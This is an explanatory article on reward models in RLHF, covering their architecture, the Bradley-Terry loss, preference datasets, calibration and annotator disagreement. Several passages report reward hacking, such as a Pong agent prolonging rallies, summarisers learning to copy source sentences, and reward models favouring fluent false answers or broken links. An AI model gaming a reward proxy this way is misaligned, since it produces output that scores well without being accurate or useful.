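# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: their construction, size, training data and effect on the models they train

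## What a reward model is and where it sits in RLHF

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another neural network during training. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of adapting a language model to what people want. People first compare responses and mark the better ones. Developers fit the reward model to those judgments, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for any rule that selects actions. A chatbot's users interact only with the policy, although the reward model's scores have helped shape its answers.

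### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. To write a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Since the pick is partly random, one prompt can yield many different responses.

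The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them, usually written 175B. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce some measure of error. The first and largest round is pretraining, which reduces the model's error in predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3 into a new model, InstructGPT, took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

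Pretraining yields a model that continues text, and a continuation may not be what the user wanted. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user tells GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old, the model might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because such text could plausibly come next on a random web page. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*. Pretraining captures the statistics of language, which need not serve the user's goal.

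### Why people cannot do all the scoring

Reinforcement learning can train a model on the goal itself. The policy produces a response, the response receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that responses with high rewards become more probable. For some tasks a short program can compute the reward, by checking the final answer to a sum or running software against tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Nobody can write a comparable test for a good explanation of the Moon landing, and Chaudhari and colleagues make the same point about humour, for which objective criteria are very hard to define. People can still recognise a good reply when they read one, so the reward has to be based on their judgements.

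People are too slow to supply the reward directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called that approach "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Language models also need a lot of practice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had each policy write 2 million responses during training. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took roughly five seconds to compare two very short video clips. At five seconds per response, one person would need about 2,800 hours to judge all 2 million, and would have to start again for the next run.

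Having people score responses during training would also cause delays. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained each of InstructGPT's policies on about 256,000 responses, in batches of 512. Each of the roughly 500 batches needed its scores before the next could begin, so expensive hardware would have stood idle while people read.

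A reward model removes this bottleneck because people need to judge only a modest sample. A network learns to predict their judgments and then scores everything else. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human judgments for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarisation, compared with the 2 million responses that needed scores. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' activity and estimated that this reduced the feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. For an Atari game, a day of computing cost them about $25, and the matching human labour would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Since the two costs were already similar, asking people fewer questions would have brought little further benefit.

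### One prompt through three stages

OpenAI built InstructGPT in three stages, and the Moon-landing prompt shows what happens in each.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. A contractor reads a prompt and writes a good answer, known as a demonstration, and training raises the probability that the model produces that answer. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step and employed about 40 contractors across the whole project. The resulting model is much more likely to answer a request than to continue its text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a weakness of imitation is that the training error doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless synonym.

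The next stage trains the reward model, mostly on answers written by the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model writes four answers to the Moon-landing prompt. One explains gravity, one says only that the Moon is a satellite of the Earth, one describes the astronauts' trip in words a small child knows, and one describes it in the language of an encyclopedia. A contractor ranks them from best to worst. The ranking is then split into comparisons, the basic units of a reward model's training data, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Four ranked answers give six comparisons, and nine, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once, give 36. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

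A second network, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, trains on these comparisons until it tends to give the preferred response the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices by assuming that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. A network that returns a single number is called a scalar reward model. A more recent kind, the generative reward model, outputs its evaluation as text.

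The next stage is reinforcement learning. The policy, which starts as the SFT model, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model takes in the prompt and the finished answer and returns a score, say 2 for the answer about astronauts and −1 for the one about gravity. An algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody writes or ranks answers at this stage, so the roughly 31,000 prompts carried no human labels. The policy answered each prompt about eight times on average. Axios reported that the finished InstructGPT began its answer "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", then said that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see.

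A prompt need not pass through all three stages. OpenAI assembled a separate prompt set for each stage, and Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the paper does not document whether the sets shared any prompts. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model to them. Or they can skip reinforcement learning and use best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing any parameters.

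### The four networks

During reinforcement learning, the policy and the reward model run alongside two other networks, one of which is a frozen copy of the SFT model called the reference copy. The training program compares the policy's probabilities with the reference copy's and subtracts a penalty from the reward as the two drift apart. The drift is measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

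That closeness matters because the reward model's score is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for human judgment, and it is least reliable on text unlike the model's training data. If the policy moves far enough, the proxy can keep rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this divergence overoptimisation, and in experiments they track real quality with a reference score called the gold reward. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward to score higher without doing the task better. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

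The remaining network is the value function, or critic. It predicts the reward a complete answer will get from a partly written one. The algorithm adjusts the policy according to how far the actual reward was above or below this prediction. This is less noisy than using the raw score, because a score of 2 means little when almost every answer to the prompt gets a 2. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own parameters because, in a shared network, its early updates could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. They started it as a copy of the reward model, and InstructGPT's value function was started the same way. Newer algorithms such as GRPO don't use a value function, according to the Manning edition of Lambert's book.

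| Network | Starts as | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pretrained language model | Trains | Writes responses for ranking | Trains |
| Reference copy | SFT model | Absent | Absent | Frozen |
| Reward model | Usually the SFT model with a new final layer | Absent | Trains | Frozen |
| Value function | Reward model | Absent | Absent | Trains |

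Only the policy goes to users, but the other three models add to the expense of training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) published an open reproduction of the summarisation work, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They note that training typically requires holding three or four models in the memory of the graphics processors. For their largest policy, they moved the reference copy and the reward model to the main processor.

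### From video games to text

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years before anyone applied the idea to large language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 of these judgments performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 judgments, the agents matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never learned to clear the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less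 than an hour of human time.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added expert demonstrations. The agent first imitated an expert and then improved on that policy with a reward model, the same order InstructGPT later used.

Ziegler and colleagues extended RLHF to text in 2019, fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages in a vivid, descriptive style, and after 5,000 comparisons people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. The policies trained to summarise became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Contractors preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but liked them no better than the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some contractors looked for copying as a quick check on accuracy. If so, the reward model had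 learned this shortcut from the contractors' comparisons, and the policy had learned to copy because copying earned a higher reward.

Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, supervised the contractors more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons, working with Reddit posts that their writers had summarized. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3B policy trained on human feedback to the writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Length explains part of the advantage, since the policies had learned to write longer summaries, but the added details could be useful. When a 20-year-old asked for advice about a date at the beach, the imitating model's summary mentioned the beach and the request for advice. The summary by the policy trained on human feedback also mentioned that this was a first ever date, that the pair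 would cycle there, and that the writer was nervous.

InstructGPT extended the method from a single task to the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. A single 6B-parameter reward model scored policies of every size. Contractors preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API.

Leading models now go through many rounds of training, by Lambert's account, and much of the reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards. DeepSeek used verifiable rewards for the large-scale reinforcement learning of R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and added preference reward models to them in the final stage. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, began as about ten or more specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers then merged the specialists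 by training one final model to match them.

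## How a language model is turned into a scorer

A scalar reward model reuses all of a language model except its final layer. For each token in a text, the language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in the context of everything before it. The final layer, called the unembedding layer, converts the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. Developers replace this layer with a much smaller one, the scalar head, which converts the hidden state into a single number.

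Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) made this replacement in Llama 2, Meta's family of open models. The old layer returned about 32,000 numbers at each position, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the new layer, called the head, returned one. The rest of the architecture stayed the same. The head multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Huang and colleagues started the weights at small random values, so the scores meant nothing until training had adjusted the head and the layers beneath it.

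The head can return a number at every token, but developers use only the one at a special marker they add to the end of the response. A hidden state reflects only the text up to its own position, and a closing phrase can reverse the meaning of the text before it. Huang and colleagues printed the scores at every position for one summary, which ended with the words "leave me alone?". The score was −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. In every reward model they trained, scores before the end marker were almost always negative. Training corrects only the score at the marker and leaves the others unconstrained, so the earlier scores are not judgments of an unfinished summary.

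A response that hits the length limit before producing the marker has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give such responses a fixed reward of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

### From choices to a loss

Contractors supply choices, while the network has to produce scores. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two by giving each response a positive strength. The probability that a person picks response A over response B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Reward models use e raised to the power of the score as the strength, so for scores a and b:

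P(A preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^a gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the dataset is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. The loss for one comparison is therefore −ln P, where P is the probability that the model assigned to the contractor's choice. If the model assigned A a probability of 0.69, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, when the contractor chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, when the contractor chose B.

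Each training step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The size of this adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, the probability the model had assigned to the wrong choice. This probability is 0.31 when the preferred response scores 0.8 higher and 0.02 when it scores 4 higher, so comparisons the model already gets right by a wide margin hardly affect the parameters.

The plain loss treats slight and strong preferences alike. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to rate the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. They subtracted a margin from the score gap before computing the loss, using larger margins for stronger preferences. With a margin of 0.5, a gap of 0.8 counts as 0.3, which raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.55 and the magnitude of its gradient with respect to the gap from 0.31 to 0.43.

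| Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability of the contractor's choice | Loss | Loss with a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The margin made Meta's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the response the annotator chose gets the higher score. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the finished model's accuracy was 80.7% where annotators had marked one response as significantly better, but only 54.7%, slightly above chance, where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear cases matter most for improving the policy. The margin also pushes scores further apart than the plain formula would, so the gaps tend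 to overstate the odds that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring response.

### Why only differences matter

Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the difference between any two scores, so it doesn't change the loss. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because the two responses in a comparison always answer the same prompt. A reward model could therefore score all poems around 9 and all arithmetic around 3 without increasing its training loss.

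Huang and colleagues found that training only loosely fixes the overall level of a reward model's scores. They trained each size of model four times with different random seeds. The four 2.8B models ranked responses about equally well, with a validation accuracy of 66.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, but their average scores on the validation data varied with a standard deviation of about 2.4.

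Developers usually re-centre the scores before reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Huang and colleagues did the same for summaries by running the reward model over the human-written examples, computing the average score and building the correction into the head. A positive score then means the response scored above the average for human-written examples.

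Re-centring doesn't change the ranking of any two finished responses, but it affects how scores combine with fixed rewards. If ordinary summaries scored around −5, the −1 for a missing end marker would be the higher reward, and the policy would learn never to finish. A single constant can't remove differences in score between prompts, but the value function can account for much of that variation.

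Re-centring also lets researchers compare reward models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models of seven sizes at Anthropic, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before plotting the models' scores together, they subtracted each model's average score on a shared set of several thousand samples. They also converted score gaps into Elo points, as used in chess, at about 174 points per unit of score. The gap of 0.8 in the example above is roughly 140 points.

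### Ranked lists and a single pass

When contractors rank several responses to one prompt, the resulting comparisons overlap. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, so the reward model could train on each response up to eight times in a single pass through the data. As a result, it overfitted within that pass, learning the particular examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

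To solve this, they kept all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaged their losses in a single update. Suppose a contractor ranks the four Moon-landing answers, from best to worst, as astronauts for a child, encyclopedia, gravity and satellite, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.5. The six pairs have score gaps from 0.4 to 1.7 and losses from 0.51 down to 0.17, with an average loss of 0.35. The parameters then change once, based on the whole ranking. Dividing by the number of comparisons also stops a prompt with nine responses from outweighing a prompt with four.

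The method also saves computing time, because the network processes each response once and its score is reused in every comparison. Ouyang and colleagues put 64 prompts in a batch, for up to 2,304 comparisons, and dropped ties. Touvron and colleagues collected only two responses per prompt, mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts, which also avoided the problem of overlap.

Even with the comparisons grouped, Ouyang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, or one pass through the training data. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% barely affected the results, but further epochs quickly worsened the loss on validation data. A network with billions of parameters can easily memorise a comparison, which records only a single choice between two texts. Touvron and colleagues and Bai and colleagues also trained for one epoch to limit overfitting.

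By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised fine-tuning models for 16 epochs, although the validation loss started to worsen after the first, because the extra training improved the scores these models received from both the reward model and human raters.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models for *RewardBench 2* and found that more than one epoch can help, which weakens the one-epoch rule for reward models too. On most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response higher than three wrong ones. The two findings may be compatible because they are based on different measures. Further training can make a model overconfident, which raises its loss on the comparisons it gets wrong, without changing which response it ranks first.

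### Choosing the starting network

The scalar head is new, but the rest of the reward model comes from an existing model, which developers have to choose. Touvron and colleagues started from checkpoints (saved versions) of the chat model itself, so that the reward model would contain the information the chat model had learned. They argued that a mismatch in information could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce. For example, if the chat model has learned an obscure date and the reward model has not, the reward model has no basis for scoring the true date above a plausible false one.

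Ouyang and colleagues started their final reward model from a 6B GPT-3 that had already been trained on public datasets for tasks such as question answering. They said they chose this model mostly for historical reasons, and they got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model. All three were versions of GPT-3 and shared most of what they had learned in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the reward model and the policy come from different families.

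Malik and colleagues tested a wider range of starting points and found that reward models' abilities varied with the base model, even when the base models belonged to the same family and differed only in their later training. In the benchmark's public rankings, two 8B reward models from Skywork's second series also scored differently. The one built on Llama 3.1 scored 84.1 and the one built on Qwen3 scored 78.4, although the base model may not be the only difference between them. Malik and colleagues also found that a policy can do much worse when its reward model comes from a different lineage than its own. This is consistent with Meta's argument for a shared starting point, but a gap in knowledge between the two models is only one possible cause.

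The starting network can also pass on preferences that nobody chose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma scored single words associated with two broad values that psychologists distinguish: agency (achievement and control) and communion (relationships with others). During training, the Gemma reward model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model did the opposite, raising its scores for words such as "marriages" and "families" and lowering them for words such as "accuracy" and "decision".

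Enough preference data can therefore overcome some of the inherited bias, but a clear gap remained in one group of reward models after training on more than 630,000 preferences. These models keep the original language head alongside the scalar one, and an extra training term preserves their ability to generate text. The researchers suggest that this may help the biases persist. They tested only two base models and two kinds of value, so the size of the effect for other models and values is unknown.

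### Preference model pretraining

Anthropic added a training phase between pretraining and human feedback for its reward models, which it calls preference models. Bai and colleagues first pretrained a language model, then trained it on comparisons made from data on public websites, and finally trained it on contractors' feedback about responses from Anthropic's own models. They cut the learning rate to a tenth of its pretraining value in the second phase and a hundredth in the third.

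The public comparisons came from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and needed no new labelling. On Stack Exchange and Reddit, votes showed which of two answers or comments readers preferred. On Wikipedia, a section counted as better after an editor had removed suspected vandalism than before. A network trained on millions of these pairs has already learned something about telling good text from bad, so it needs fewer of the expensive human comparisons.

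Earlier experiments at Anthropic had shown that training the network first on votes from websites helps even when the websites have little in common with the final task. The gains were larger with 500 final comparisons than with 5,000, and models below about a billion parameters gained little. The researchers also found that the network did better if it learned to label one answer "good" and the other "bad" instead of learning which ranked higher, even though this discards part of the information in the votes. Accuracy on the final tasks rose by about 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers think a detailed ranking learned from one website may conflict with the ranking needed later, and the network then has to unlearn it.

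### Calibration

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 69%, which developers can check against how often people choose the higher-scoring response in pairs with that gap. A reward model is well calibrated if its predictions match the actual frequencies across the whole range of gaps. A model can be accurate, ranking most pairs correctly, and still be poorly calibrated because its predicted probabilities are too high or too low.

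In 2022, Bai and colleagues measured calibration on comparisons held out from training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the formula very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with their rankings more often than the score gaps implied. The researchers limited their conclusions to responses similar to the training data.

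Huang and colleagues applied the same test to more varied data. Their training set covered 47 pairings of summary-writing models and other sources, and their validation set covered 241. Accuracy still rose with the gap, but it matched the formula poorly. Accuracy also varied widely between batches of validation data, from 51% to 77% for the 1B reward model, so the same gap could hardly have corresponded to the same accuracy in every batch.

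Good responses are harder to rank than poor ones. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Part of this decline does not reflect a flaw in the reward model, since two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and the formula predicts more disagreement about close pairs. The other causes they list are that sophisticated responses take more ability to tell apart and that the training data contains fewer of them. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards these high-scoring responses, which the reward model ranks less reliably.

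Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The reward model's scores predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices indicated. A good part of the discrepancy arose because the predictions were based on single replies added to existing dialogues, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models.

Score gaps may also not be additive. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 points above C, the formula predicts that people will choose A over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true figure for A over C to be lower, even if both smaller gaps were accurate. Using a single scale means assuming that all responses differ in the same way, but A may beat B on clarity while B beats C on accuracy.

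Anthropic's reward models made their worst errors on text unlike the responses that crowdworkers had compared. One test prompt was a request for help understanding US presidential elections. In the better answer, the assistant admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, while the worse answer was a fluent explanation with false figures for the number of electors. The reward models strongly favoured the false explanation, so a large gap in scores did not guarantee that the higher-scoring answer was right. Bai and colleagues think the reward models may have made this mistake because researchers had written both answers, whereas language models had written all the responses in the human feedback data.

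Reward models get little direct evidence that two responses are equally good, because Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties and Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons when a worker was unsure. Malik and colleagues test how reward models score equally good answers, using questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than any gap among the right answers. If "red" scores far above "green", reinforcement learning will teach the policy to answer "red" every time. The Skywork model with the highest overall score got 81.2 on this part of the benchmark, behind several models that ranked below it overall.

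Even well-calibrated scores have no absolute meaning, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that this makes it hard to set a trustworthy threshold for accepting a response. Its method instead keeps the next-token prediction layer and uses it to assign a probability to each rating in a fixed set. Suppose the preferred response has a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2, while the rejected one is equally likely to get a 2 or a 1. The preferred response then gets the higher rating with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and training increases this probability.

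A wide spread of ratings indicates model uncertainty, which a single score cannot show. The researchers also used labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie parts of the rating scale to absolute quality. They report accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. The quality labels contributed little to those gains, changing the average across four benchmarks by less than one point in either direction. They mainly help by giving the ratings a fixed meaning, but they require collecting judgments of quality as well as comparisons.

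## The preference data a reward model learns from

Developers decide where the prompts come from, which models write the responses and what to tell the people who judge those responses. Each decision affects what the reward model learns to score highly.

### Prompts and responses

OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. Of the 33,207 training prompts, 26,584 came from people using Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, after OpenAI notified them that it might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts per user and filtered out personal information. Contractors wrote the other 6,623. OpenAI needed contractor-written prompts to get started because GPT-3's users seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, and only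 about 15% were questions.

At Anthropic and Meta, labellers wrote prompts as they worked. A crowdworker using Anthropic's interface chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, chose one and continued the conversation from there. Each conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Workers chose the better reply when collecting helpfulness data, but when collecting harmlessness data they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the worse reply, so those conversations grew more harmful as they went on. Bai and colleagues came to believe this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. The data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but was less suited to teaching good behaviour, and they advised other developers to have workers choose the better reply.

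A reward model learns little from a choice between two nearly identical responses, so developers try to make the responses differ. Touvron and colleagues sampled them from two variants of Llama 2's chat model and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 17 models from several companies and took the two responses in each pair from different models. Its prompts came from public collections of people's conversations with chatbots.

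### What labellers reward

OpenAI told its contractors that a good response is helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness included writing clearly, not rambling, and not assuming that "football" means American football. These goals conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones OpenAI used to judge the finished policy.

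Anthropic gave looser instructions and mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the combined judgment of many people would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn to reward invented links.

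Detailed instructions can also have side effects. Nvidia asked its programming annotators to consider whether code was correct, had enough comments and followed an established style. A reward model trained only on their comparisons picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench, a benchmark where correctness is the only criterion for code. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attention to style partly explains this result.

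### Handling disagreement

For HelpSteer3, three to five people independently judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Each also wrote a sentence or two explaining the choice. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and rounded their average to a whole number. They discarded the pair if those three ratings differed by more than two points, or if anyone had marked both responses as invalid.

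Suppose five people give ratings of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The procedure keeps 2, 2 and 1, which average to 1.67, and rounds this to a label of 2. The label does not reflect the two people who preferred the other response. Ratings of 1, 1 and −1 average to 0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie. The researchers published such ties but did not train on them.

After the researchers removed outlying ratings and disputed pairs, the remaining ratings had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The filtering accounts for part of this high agreement.

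The company that recruits the annotators may also affect their ratings. Scale AI's annotators, who rated English and programming tasks, gave ratings that clustered around −2 and 2, while those from Translated, who rated tasks in other languages, gave ratings that clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, although the prompts in other languages may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses.

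### How much data there is

Many developers reuse public comparisons instead of hiring people to make new ones. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024), from the Chinese company Skywork, selected about 80,000 pairs from seven public datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
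|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses | Mostly SFT models | About 40 contractors |
| Anthropic, first phase, 2022 | 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons | A 52B model before RLHF | Crowdworkers |
| Anthropic, best-of-n phase | 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons | The same kind of model, with a reward model usually picking the best of 16 responses | Crowdworkers |
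| Anthropic, online phase | 22,000 helpfulness comparisons | Policies trained with RLHF and updated about weekly | Crowdworkers |
| Llama 2, in-house, 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Variants of Llama 2's chat model | Meta's annotators |
| Llama 2, including public data | 2,919,326 comparisons | People and many models | Mixed |
| Skywork-Reward, 2024 | 81,973 pairs | Mostly Llama 3.1 models | A reward model (73%), people (17%) and GPT-4 (10%) |
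| HelpSteer3, 2025 | 40,476 pairs, including ties | 17 models | More than 6,400 annotators |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million | Many models | People, language models and reward models |

Counts of preference data use different units. InstructGPT's rankings amount to between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, including the ties that OpenAI later removed. More than a million of the public comparisons in Meta's collection came from Stack Exchange. Meta mixed its sources in different proportions for its helpfulness and safety reward models.

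These datasets are all much smaller than the text used in pretraining. A prompt and response in Meta's collection average about 600 tokens together, including any earlier conversation. At two responses per comparison, the whole collection comes to about 3.5 billion tokens, while Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion, more than 500 times as many. For each comparison, Meta's annotators chose one of two responses and one of four strengths of preference, which makes eight possible answers, or three bits. All 1.4 million in-house judgments would therefore fit in about half a megabyte. A reward model can learn from so little data because it starts as a language model that has already learned a lot about text.

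### How far people agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the choices of people whose judgments were not in their training data. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Accuracy was 69.6% for the people left out and 72.4% for those in the training data. Most of what the reward models had learned therefore applied to new people, although all the contractors had passed the same screening.

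Disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can be, but the limit may be higher than 72.6%. A perfect reward model would always pick the response that most people prefer. Suppose contractors all agreed on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two of them would then agree about 73% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match a contractor's choice just as often. If every pair instead split them 84 to 16, two contractors would still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect reward model would be right 84% of the time. OpenAI's 72.4% accuracy could therefore have been almost the best possible or about 11 points short of it, depending on how the disagreements were spread across pairs.

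Agreement was lower at Anthropic, where researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because training on many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

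Some pairs of responses are much harder to judge than others, for both people and reward models. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model's accuracy fell from 94.3% on the clearest pairs to 55.3% on near-ties. On the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 54.5%. Meta's annotators also agreed with one another less on close pairs, so some of the errors on these pairs must come from inconsistent labels, which a better reward model could not have predicted.

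### Why the data goes stale

A reward model learns to compare responses from the models that supplied its training data. Reinforcement learning then changes how the policy writes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that the reward model's accuracy can quickly fall if it is not trained on the new kind of response. For example, if an early policy often rambles, many comparisons will teach the reward model to penalise rambling. Once the policy has learned to be concise, those comparisons do little to help the reward model judge which of two concise answers is better.

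Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest chat models to gather new ones before each round of training. The first of the 14 batches contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because Meta had hired more annotators and they had become faster. The last three batches made up 45% of the total, so the dataset was weighted towards recent models. Over time, annotators moved from simple prompts to harder ones, and Meta deliberately collected longer conversations. The average example grew from 547 tokens to 1,008.

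Newer comparisons were more relevant but harder to learn from. As the chat model improved, annotators more often judged its two responses almost equally good. Meta's reward models did little better than chance on these close pairs. Even so, their accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta stopped collecting it.

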